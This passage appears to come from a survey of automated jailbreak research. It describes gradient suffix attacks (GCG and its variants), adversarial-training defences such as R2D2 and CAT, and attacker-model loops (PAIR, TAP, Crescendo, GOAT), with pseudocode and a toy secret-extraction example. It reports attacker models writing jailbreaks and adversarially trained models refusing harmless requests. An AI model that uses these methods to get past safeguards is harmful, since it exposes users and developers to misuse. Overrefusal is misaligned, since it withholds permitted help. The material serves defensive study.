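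On GPT-4o, the program was good at improving a promising attack, but a person had to write one first. The standard template failed on every request, and adding random search barely helped. A new template written for that model worked on 72% of requests, and search and self-transfer then raised the rate to 100%.

The attack also depends on what the company shows its customers. OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough for the search. These probabilities varied slightly when the researchers repeated a prompt, which made the search less efficient. Anthropic gave no probabilities, so the researchers reused suffixes they had built on GPT-4. Together with the template, these worked on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus. But Anthropic let users write the beginning of Claude's answer, and with that feature the template broke,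 without any search, every Claude model they tested. A company can block such attacks by changing the interface. OpenAI had already disabled two earlier search attacks by changing how one setting affected the probabilities it returned.

### Faster versions of GCG

Other researchers kept the gradient and tried to waste fewer evaluations. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced I-GCG, a version of GCG with three changes. They added a phrase to the target opening in which the model calls its own answer harmful, replaced several tokens per step when this helped, and started hard requests from a suffix that had worked on an easy one. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate rose from 54% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 510 to 55. Most of the speedup came from the starting suffix, which cut the average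 to 64 steps when used alone. The new target alone raised the success rate to 82% but increased the average to 955 steps.

Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of the shortlisted replacements with their ranking by actual loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the gradient was almost no help in picking the best token from the shortlist. The gradient's estimate of the loss is least reliable for tokens that the model represents very differently from the current one. Their method, Faster-GCG, penalises those tokens, which raised the agreement to 0.285. It also tries higher-ranked replacements more often and keeps a record of the suffixes it has tested to avoid repeats, which made up about 6% of GCG's evaluations.

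With these changes, Faster-GCG needed 32,000 evaluations to match what GCG achieved with 256,000. On Llama-2-7B, it took 7 minutes on one consumer graphics card and had a success rate of 66.0%, compared with 49 minutes and 65.5% for GCG. These rates are average harmfulness scores from two judge models, using the best of ten suffixes for each request, so they aren't comparable with the yes-or-no rates in other papers.

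Li and colleagues then ran both methods with the smaller budget on five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. Faster-GCG averaged 69.5% and GCG averaged 65.8%. A version with a 40-token string placed before the request averaged 78.1%, and reached 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the five. Newer small models were evidently still vulnerable to an attacker who had their weights.

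I-GCG did less well in the same comparison. It was better than GCG on Llama-2 (89.6% against 58.2%) but worse on the other four models, including Qwen3.5-4B (58.2% against 77.9%). Many papers on such attacks report their main results on Llama-2, but an improvement there may not carry over to other models.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a small predictor that estimates the gradient from calculations the model has already done to score the target. AI agents have also begun to write their own GCG variants.

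### What limits the method

Gradient search needs the target's weights, or at least its output probabilities, which mainly limits attackers outside the company. The other main limit, which affects everyone, is that the loss measures the probability of an opening phrase and not the harm in the answer.

Jia and colleagues found that a model could write the target opening and still refuse, so they changed the target. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) keeps GCG's search but changes the loss. The new loss gives more weight to the target tokens that are least likely under the model, mostly generic ones such as "Sure" and "Step", and penalises the word "I", because most refusals contain it. On Llama-2-7B, success rose from 66.0% to 99.5% and the average number of queries fell from 534 to 41. A low success rate with GCG may therefore reflect a poor choice of loss, and is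 weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attack with a better one.

Choosing a target is harder when the model reasons before it answers. To attack Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning on, Li and colleagues changed the target so that the model would end its reasoning at once and begin its answer with "Sure". Faster-GCG's success rate was 32.6%, compared with 78.7% with reasoning off. Reasoning may protect the model, or the new target may just have been harder to reach. The loss was higher with reasoning on, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

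Attacks on agents have a similar problem, since the attacker wants an action and not a sentence. In their prompt-injection tests, Hofer and colleagues first used the exact command as the target, for example the code that sends an email. Such commands are long, and one wrong character breaks them. A target in which the agent agreed to send the email worked better, even though the researchers counted a success only if the agent sent it. GCG still succeeded in only 24.1% of cases on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for an attack in which another language model wrote the injections. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable search under a realistic computing budget.

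## Why did slow attacks hold back adversarial training?

Slow gradient search is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker may need only one suffix that works, and can wait for it. A developer using adversarial training needs thousands of attacks while the model is still changing. In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued that the lack of fast automatic attacks was holding defences back because adversarial training needs new attacks at every step, weak attacks can't show whether a defence works, and people can't write enough attacks by hand.

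### Why training needs fresh attacks

Zou and colleagues ended their paper on GCG by asking whether developers could train models to resist it. They pointed to adversarial training, which had worked better than any other method for making machine-learning models robust. Researchers usually write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, x is an input, y is the right output, and L is a loss that rises as the model's output gets worse. The attacker chooses a change δ to the input from a set of allowed changes T(x). The inner part of the formula finds the change that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, E, under those worst changes. Attacks on language models usually aim at one particular harmful answer, in which case the inner part finds the change that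 makes this answer most probable.

The program has to alternate between the two parts because adjusting the weights can change which attack is strongest. In the earlier toy search, the suffix "! blue" made the model more likely to start revealing a novel's ending. If the developer trains the model to refuse when it sees "! blue", the best suffix might become "tea please", and more training on "! blue" would teach the model little.

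For image classifiers, generating attacks during adversarial training takes little computation. Jain and colleagues point out that a single gradient step can be enough, and that even strong training schemes use fewer than ten per training step. They estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

Mazeika and colleagues give figures from which we can work out what this would mean for a real training run. One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took them 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor (GPU). Their own training run, described below, had 500 steps and used eight attacks at each. If they had built every attack from scratch, the attacks alone would have taken:

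500 × 8 × 20 minutes = 80,000 minutes ≈ 1,333 GPU-hours

The 4,000 attacks would take about a week on eight GPUs, for a small model and a short run. Even with Faster-GCG, which takes 7 minutes per attack on a consumer graphics card, they would take 467 hours.

People couldn't write thousands of new attacks during a training run either, so Jain and colleagues trained on existing human attacks instead. They took prompts that Ganguli and colleagues had released, paired them with refusals, and mixed the pairs into the ordinary training data of a small open model. The pairs made up about a fifth of the resulting data.

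This barely helped against GCG, which worked on 96% of harmful requests to the model with ordinary training and on 95% or 96% after training with the human attacks, depending on the starting model. But the new models also answered 89% to 94% of harmful requests with no attack. They had hardly learned to refuse, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well training on human attacks could work with a better method. Another version of the training explicitly made the harmful answers less probable, and the resulting model repeated the same word over and over.

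### Why weak attacks can't test a defence

Developers who don't train on attacks still need them for testing. But a failed attack doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack is poor. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to tell the difference.

The first tests used ARCA and GBDA, two search methods older than GCG. The attacker could choose up to 30 tokens to make a chatbot produce a toxic phrase during an innocent conversation. ARCA was the better method against Vicuna, but it succeeded at most 8% of the time. Taken alone, this result made Vicuna's training look like a good defence.

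The researchers then tested both methods on puzzles with known solutions. To make each puzzle, they tried up to a million short strings on GPT-2, a small older model with no safety training, until one made it produce a very unlikely token. The search method then had to find any string with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of these puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. When the researchers allowed ten times as many tokens as the known solution used, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Since both methods missed most of the solutions on an easy model, we can't learn much about a harder model from their results.

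Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept both pictures and text. By adjusting a picture's pixels, they made every model they tested produce the toxic text every time. They took this as a sign that the models were vulnerable and only the text search was failing. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed. GCG came out a month later and jailbroke Vicuna on almost every request. The task was different, but the result showed that Vicuna was much less robust than ARCA's results had suggested.

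Other defences raised the same doubt. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that their perplexity filter might look strong only because the text search was weak. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long list of open problems from April 2024, included the question of how to make white-box attacks more efficient and reliable. It also suggested that more efficient attacks would make it easier to agree on a standard way of testing models.

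### R2D2: keeping a pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues avoided building every attack from scratch. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks throughout training. At each training step, the program draws eight attacks from the pool and improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model. It then trains the model on the results and puts the attacks back. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

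Over a training run, each place in the pool gets about 110 steps of GCG on average, less than a quarter of the steps in one standard attack. That is enough because the model changes little between training steps, so an attack that was strong a few steps ago is a good starting point for the next one.

The training loss has three parts. If x is the request with its suffix and t is the opening that the attack is trying to produce, then the first two are:

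L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

The "away" loss makes the attacker's opening less probable, and the "toward" loss makes a fixed refusal more probable. The away loss is 2.30 when the model has a 90% probability of producing the attacker's opening, but only 0.02 when that probability is 2%, so it has little effect once the attack has stopped working. The third part is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. Without it, the model might learn to refuse everything.

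The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. That is about a tenth of the 1,333 hours calculated above, even though it includes the training as well as the attacks.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant open models of the time. But R2D2 didn't start from Llama 2, so this difference doesn't measure what R2D2 added. A fairer comparison is with Zephyr 7B, which came from the same base model without R2D2. These are the success rates on HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests, in per cent:

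| Attack | Zephyr | Zephyr with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 83.0 | 1.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| AutoDAN (evolves human-written jailbreaks) | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 83.0 | 76.5 |

Zephyr had no safety training and answered most harmful requests without any attack, so some of the improvement comes from teaching the model to refuse. The last two rows are more worrying because the R2D2 model refused 99% of plain requests and every GCG attack, yet it complied with three quarters of requests under TAP. R2D2 was trained on suffixes, and the protection carried over poorly to requests reworded in fluent English. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues later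 adapted their own attack to the R2D2 model and got it to comply with every request they tried.

### Attacking embeddings instead of words

Another way to save time is to attack language models more like image models. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A developer with access to the model can change these numbers directly and by any amount, much like the pixels of a picture. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a training method called continuous adversarial training (CAT).

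CAT starts with a harmful request and adds a small change δ to its embeddings. It improves the change by repeating this update:

δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = δ⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here ŷ is the harmful answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the change. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, and α sets the step size. The program keeps each embedding within a fixed distance ε of its original value. Ten updates are enough for an attack. CAT then trains the model to refuse the altered request, using away and toward losses similar to R2D2's.

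Nobody could type these attacks, because a list of numbers halfway between the embeddings of "tea" and "blue" doesn't correspond to any word. The method therefore works only if a model that learns to resist altered embeddings also resists attacks made of real text.

CAT largely protected the models against GCG and PAIR. On 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, it cut GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral-7B, however, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, while PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. To check that the attacks used in training were responsible for the improvement, Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model on the same data without attacks. GCG's success rate on that model fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40.

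### How much does this save?

Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needed 299 times as many forward and backward passes through the model as CAPO, about 166 million compared with 552,960. CAPO is a variant of CAT that compares the model's answers with those of the original model, so it doesn't need ordinary conversations in its training data.

The R2D2 count depends heavily on the settings. Xhonneux and colleagues took their settings from the public code, which ran for 2,000 steps with 32 attacks at each. With the 500 steps and eight attacks described in Mazeika and colleagues' paper, the same calculation gives a saving of about 19-fold, which is still large but much less than 299-fold.

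The number of passes is also an imperfect measure of time. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) takes a related approach, in which the program alters the numbers the model computes in its inner layers. When the researchers combined this with refusal training and embedding attacks on Llama-2-7B, the result matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes. However, it used only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, because GPUs can run many passes at once.

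By 2026, the training itself could take only minutes. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied CAT to six open models, adjusting only a small set of added weights in each. The runs took 6 to 17 minutes. GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%.

### What the hardened models lost

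These methods can also make a model less useful, and common tests may not show it. R2D2 seemed to do little damage, since the hardened model scored 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. But when Xhonneux and colleagues gave it 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as HarmBench's harmful ones, it answered only 42.5% of them. The model had learned to react to phrasing as well as harm. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it refused blunt harmful requests but sometimes answered polite versions of them.

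Tests of general knowledge often missed these refusals of harmless requests because they leave out the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 harmless exam questions. Their own method, CAT, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217 of the questions, and a small Phi-3 model trained with CAT answered only 65% of the 40 blunt requests, down from 97.5%. With CAPO, the same Phi-3 model answered 90%.

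Fu and Wang found larger losses. They had a judge model compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral-7B won 91.0% of the comparisons before CAT and 15.8% after it. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell less, from 91.1% to 77.1%. Few people would want to use a model like the hardened Mistral, so low attack success rates on it aren't very useful.

### Why do altered embeddings protect against text?

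Fu and Wang also tried to explain why CAT works at all, since the attacks in training look nothing like those it later has to resist. They studied a much simpler system, a linear transformer, which is a language model's basic architecture without most of its complications. The model sees a prompt with N examples of a numerical pattern and has to predict the next value. The attacker may change the last M examples by up to ρ each, which stands in for adding a suffix. For a model trained against changes of size ε to its embeddings, they proved an upper limit on the expected error under attack:

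error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Because ε is in the denominator, training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers the upper bound on the damage that attacks on the input can do.

This explanation is plausible but limited. The formula bounds the error but doesn't give its actual value. The O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows, and the singular values come from the trained model, so changing ε could change them too. Fitting a numerical pattern is also a very different task from refusing a harmful request.

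The formula suggests that a model will be more robust if its singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang penalized uneven ones. On Vicuna-7B, the model's win rate in comparisons rose from 36.7% with plain CAT to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The new version also gave the losses on harmful requests a fifth of the weight they had in plain CAT, which alone could explain the improvement on Vicuna.

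### Was the argument right?

Slow attacks held back adversarial training when they relied on white-box search over tokens. A standard GCG attack was far too slow to repeat thousands of times during training, and R2D2 and CAT were both attempts to avoid that delay. Carlini and colleagues were right that a failed attack was poor evidence of robustness.

Faster training methods didn't fully solve the problem of slow testing. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on only 40 requests because GCG and similar attacks took so much compute. They found that a model's loss under embedding attacks closely tracked its loss under GCG, so the faster embedding attacks might replace GCG in some tests. But they checked this only on versions of one small Gemma model, and resistance to GCG doesn't reliably predict resistance to other attacks. After CAT, Mistral-7B resisted most GCG attacks, but most PAIR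 attacks still succeeded.

Slow attacks had some advantages for defenders too. Jain and colleagues argued that if attackers also have limited computing power, a defence that makes the search require much more computation is useful even if it can't stop every attack. They did not assume that text search would stay weak, and wrote that this "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

The argument's weak point was its assumption that automatic attacks in general need as much computation as token search. None of the evidence showed that readable attacks would stay scarce. PAIR was public by October 2023, and its paper's title gave the number of queries needed for a jailbreak as twenty, while a standard GCG run takes 256,000 evaluations. In Mazeika and colleagues' own results, readable attacks succeeded where GCG failed completely. *Foundational Challenges* noted growing evidence that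 language models could write jailbreaks for other models and for copies of themselves. It warned that a more capable model could write more sophisticated attacks, in which case the supply of readable jailbreaks would grow as models improved.

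## How does one language model write jailbreaks for another?

A language model can read a refusal, guess at the reason and write a better prompt, which is much of what a human tester does. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) automated this process with a program called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It needs only black-box access and writes its attacks in ordinary English. PAIR and the programs that followed it look for jailbreaks, not prompt injections.

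### The PAIR loop

PAIR uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker's system prompt states the goal, gives examples of prompts that might achieve it, and explains why they might work. Before each new prompt, the attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve.

```
repeat for each of 30 streams:
    history = empty
    repeat up to 3 times:
        prompt  = attacker(goal, history)
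        reply   = target(prompt)
        verdict = judge(prompt, reply)
        if verdict is "success": stop and return prompt
        add prompt, reply and verdict to history
```

The streams are independent, so a run uses at most 90 queries. Within a stream, the attacker's context includes all its earlier attempts, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so the target can't detect a series of suspicious requests.

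Suppose a developer trains a toy chatbot never to reveal the code word "lantern". The attacker model first writes a prompt in the voice of a forgetful colleague who needs the word, and the chatbot refuses. The attacker records that the chatbot recognises a plain request, so its second prompt requests a quiz-show scene in which the host reads out the code word. The chatbot writes the scene, but the host only holds up a sealed envelope, and the judge scores this as a failure too. The attacker records that the chatbot will write about the code word as long as the word doesn't appear, so its third prompt requests a seven-line poem in which the first letters of the lines spell it. The chatbot writes the poem, the judge scores it as a success, and the search stops after three queries.

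Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. It jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88% of them, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. It did badly on Llama-2 (4%) and on two early Claude models (3% and 0%). Successful attacks took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target, but these averages exclude failed attacks, which used all 90 queries allowed. An attack on Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on an A100. Because PAIR's prompts were readable, a perplexity filter on Vicuna only reduced its success rate from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%.

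These targets are long out of date, but the experiments also showed which parts of the loop mattered. Most jailbreaks came from the first or second query in a stream, and later revisions produced fewer and fewer. PAIR therefore owed much of its success to starting new streams. The attacker's instructions also made a difference. The researchers wrote three versions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and the role-play version alone found 82 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

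### What branching and pruning add

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). TAP writes four revisions of a failed prompt, where PAIR writes one, and continues from the most promising. A model called the evaluator judges which are most promising and checks each prompt before TAP sends it to the target.

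```
leaves = one empty history
repeat up to 10 times:
    for each leaf: attacker writes 4 new prompts
    evaluator removes prompts that have drifted off the goal
    target answers the remaining prompts
    evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10
    if any score is 10: stop and return that prompt
    leaves = the 10 highest-scoring attempts, with their histories
```

After the quiz show prompt fails, for example, TAP might write four new prompts, one of which asks for a poem about a locked door. The chatbot would write that poem, but the prompt no longer asks for the code word, so the evaluator removes it before it uses up a query.

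With these settings a full search could send up to 340 prompts, but most searches stopped much earlier. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests, using the same attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge for both:

| Target | TAP: success | TAP: average queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
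| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

Llama-2 was still hard to break with readable prompts, although GCG succeeded on 54% of the same requests.

To find out what each change contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times per request and needed only one success. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. Removing the check lowers the success rate because off-topic prompts can fill the ten places kept for the next round and push out on-topic ones.

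### Attacks that hold a conversation

PAIR and TAP look for a single prompt that works by itself. In a multi-turn attack, the target also reads its earlier answers. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduces Crescendo, an attack that exploits this. It escalates in small steps, as human testers do, and each new message refers to what the model has just written.

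A mild example with Llama-2 70B shows how much those references matter. The researchers asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of one swear word, and then for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance that the model would agree to the last request from the probability that its answer would start with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". The chance was 99.9% with the original prompts, below 1% when they named the word instead of writing "it", and 17.3% when they left out the opening question.

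Their automated version uses GPT-4 as the attacker, with a record of every question so far, a summary of each answer and the judge's scores. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the target's conversation, so that the refusal can't influence later answers, but keeps it in the attacker's record and tries another wording. It can do this up to ten times per conversation. In a test on 50 harmful requests, with ten conversations for each, 56.2% of conversations succeeded when GPT-4 was the target, and at least one succeeded for 98% of the requests. PAIR's figures in the same test were 40.0% and 76%.

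*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Generative Offensive Agent Tester. GOAT gives an attacker model descriptions of seven known techniques, such as fictional settings, which it can choose from and combine. Before each message, the attacker writes down what it observed in the last reply, how close it is to the goal and which technique to use next. It keeps these notes, but the target sees only the message. If the target refuses, the attacker changes technique and continues the conversation without going back to an earlier turn. When each request was tried in ten five-turn conversations, at least one succeeded for 97% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 88% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

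*X-Teaming* (2025) plans further ahead. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), the program first writes a strategy with a persona, a context, an approach and a plan for each turn, then adapts the later messages to the target's replies. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which used the attack as a baseline, gives the default limits as seven turns and four attempts to improve each message. If the conversation fails, the program starts again with a different strategy.

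All these programs need someone to supply the goal. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a description of a safety policy and lets it invent its own opening messages, using text and images. The program keeps a permanent log of which openings worked, and the attacker uses this log to write better ones. The program also keeps the current conversation in a separate memory, which it clears at the end. The attacker can also invent techniques as it goes.

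| Program | What the attacker plans | What it remembers | What it does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Crescendo | The next small step | Its questions, summaries of answers, scores | Deletes the question and rewords it |
| GOAT | The technique for the next message | The conversation and its own notes | Changes technique and continues |
| X-Teaming | A strategy for the whole conversation | The conversation and the plan | Revises the message, and changes strategy if the conversation fails |
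| FERRET | An opening, then the technique for each message | The conversation and a log of past openings | Continues to the turn limit, then tries a new opening |

FERRET succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick in 21.7% of three-turn conversations, and GOAT in 18.1%. On GPT-4o the rates were 18.7% and 15.2%, and on Claude 3 Haiku 15.3% and 13.8%. GOAT's rates are far lower here than in its own paper mainly because Mehrabi and colleagues counted every conversation separately, whereas GOAT had ten attempts at each request in the earlier tests. The goals, the judge and the number of turns also differed. Limiting FERRET to one turn cut its success rate on Maverick to 13.7%, so the later turns contributed more to its success than its better openings did.

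Holding a conversation isn't always the best use of a fixed number of queries, though. In a larger comparison, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that PAIR and TAP generally beat Crescendo when given the same number of queries, although Crescendo did better on some of the more resistant targets. They suspect that Crescendo's original results depended heavily on using GPT-4 as the attacker.

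### Does a more capable attacker do better?

Panfilov and colleagues tested language models as jailbreak writers on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 22 attackers came from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The 29 targets included the original versions of these models and closed models such as Gemini, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o-series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

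Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, which would have made their skill hard to measure. The researchers therefore trained every attacker model not to refuse, and checked that this changed its exam scores by at most four percentage points. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 tries each. For each combination of attacker and target, they kept the result of the most successful attack.

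They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. The best attacker scored 62%. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the capability gap is:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 89% to 99% counts for more than going from 20% to 30%. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the attack success rate (ASR). The median line, leaving out targets that fitted poorly, was:

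logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

This is an S-shaped curve when we convert it back to percentages. Some examples:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 0.9 | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 40% | 62% | −0.9 | 9% |
| 62% | 85% | −1.2 | 5% |

An attacker's average success across targets rose roughly linearly with its exam score. Targets became harder to jailbreak as their own scores rose, and attack success fell most sharply once a target outscored the strongest attacker. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted the results on closed reasoning models fairly well. A deployed model therefore becomes easier to jailbreak when someone releases a stronger open model, even if the deployed model hasn't changed.

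Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that persuasion is part of the skill, but the correlation is weak evidence for this because better models score higher on nearly everything.

The more serious problem is that exam scores don't measure safety training. Newer models tend to be more capable, but developers may also have put more work into their defences, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. AISI found a much weaker link between capability and robustness, though it studied human attackers and prompt injection.

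The study also used the curve to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, assuming a person would score 89.8% on the exam. On the median line, that person would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable model and 11% against one that scored 95%. This is a guess about people based entirely on data from programs. An exam score is a poor measure of the skill of someone who has spent years breaking chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that people carry tricks from one task to the next, which these attacks don't do. Reinforcement learning can also make a model a better attacker than its exam score suggests.

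### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models write out a plan before they answer, and the target never sees it. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested whether such models could run an attack without a framework like PAIR or X-Teaming. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one system prompt containing the goal, some persuasive strategies and advice on handling refusals. Each then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests, for a total of 25,200 messages. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

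The headline success rate was 97.14%, but it doesn't mean that 97% of conversations succeeded. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker–target pairs produced a reply with the top score. The rates for individual models tell us more:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from any target | Target | Requests with a top score from any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
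| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Success depended heavily on the target model. Between them, four attackers got a top-scoring reply from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70 requests.

In a control experiment, the researchers sent the requests directly. Even DeepSeek-V3, the worst target on this measure, gave top-scoring replies to only about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly raised the success rate. To test whether reasoning mattered, the researchers also used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as an attacker with the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs reasoning to achieve high success rates.

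That goes further than the evidence. The control covered one model and a subset of the requests, and replies to that model's attacks had a higher average harm score (0.885) than replies to attacks by Qwen3 235B (0.55), which is a reasoning model. GOAT and Crescendo also did well with attackers that weren't reasoning models, though both methods gave the attacker more structure. The experiment does show that some reasoning models need very little structure. They still needed advice, because a bare order to jailbreak the target didn't seem to work, and their strategies mostly came from the system prompt.

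### Where the loop fails

An attacker model may refuse to write jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues used the safety-trained GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker, its success rate on Vicuna was 69%, compared with 88% when Mixtral was the attacker. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped after a successful jailbreak, citing ethical concerns. To avoid refusals, model developers can use an internal model trained only to be helpful, as Meta did for GOAT. People without such a model have to train the refusals out of an open model or prompt a closed one into helping, as in the study *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*.

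Models that agree to write jailbreaks can also stray from the task. Qwen3 235B often explained its strategy to the target, and sometimes began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues trained models not to refuse, but some of these models answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing an attack. They stopped doing this after extra training on following ordinary instructions.

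Attacker models also repeat themselves. When Chao and colleagues let a PAIR stream run for more than 50 rounds, its success rate fell because the attacker kept producing similar prompts. Short streams, branching and trying a new strategy after a failure can all limit this, and some later programs draw on a stored library of strategies.

The judge causes a different kind of failure, because a search that stops at the first accepted answer will also stop at the first failure the judge wrongly accepts. PAIR's judge wrongly accepted 7% of the failed attempts in a labelled test set. If such errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would have an 82% chance of accepting at least one of 24 failed attempts. Real errors aren't independent, since a flat refusal is easy to recognise, and PAIR's judge accepted no attempts on Claude 2. The risk is greatest with replies that sound cooperative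 but contain nothing useful.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report a 100% success rate on all 36 of their targets, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, for an attack that a small open model runs on one consumer graphics card. But the judge that ended each search also produced the reported rate, so, as they acknowledge, the figure shows that the search eventually produced an attempt that its own judge counted as a success. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by having a separate judge score every attempt afterwards. They also found that the choice of judge inside PAIR hardly affected whether any of 25 attempts worked. A better judge helped only when they tested just the attempt it ranked highest.

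## Do automated attackers depend on ideas that people had first?

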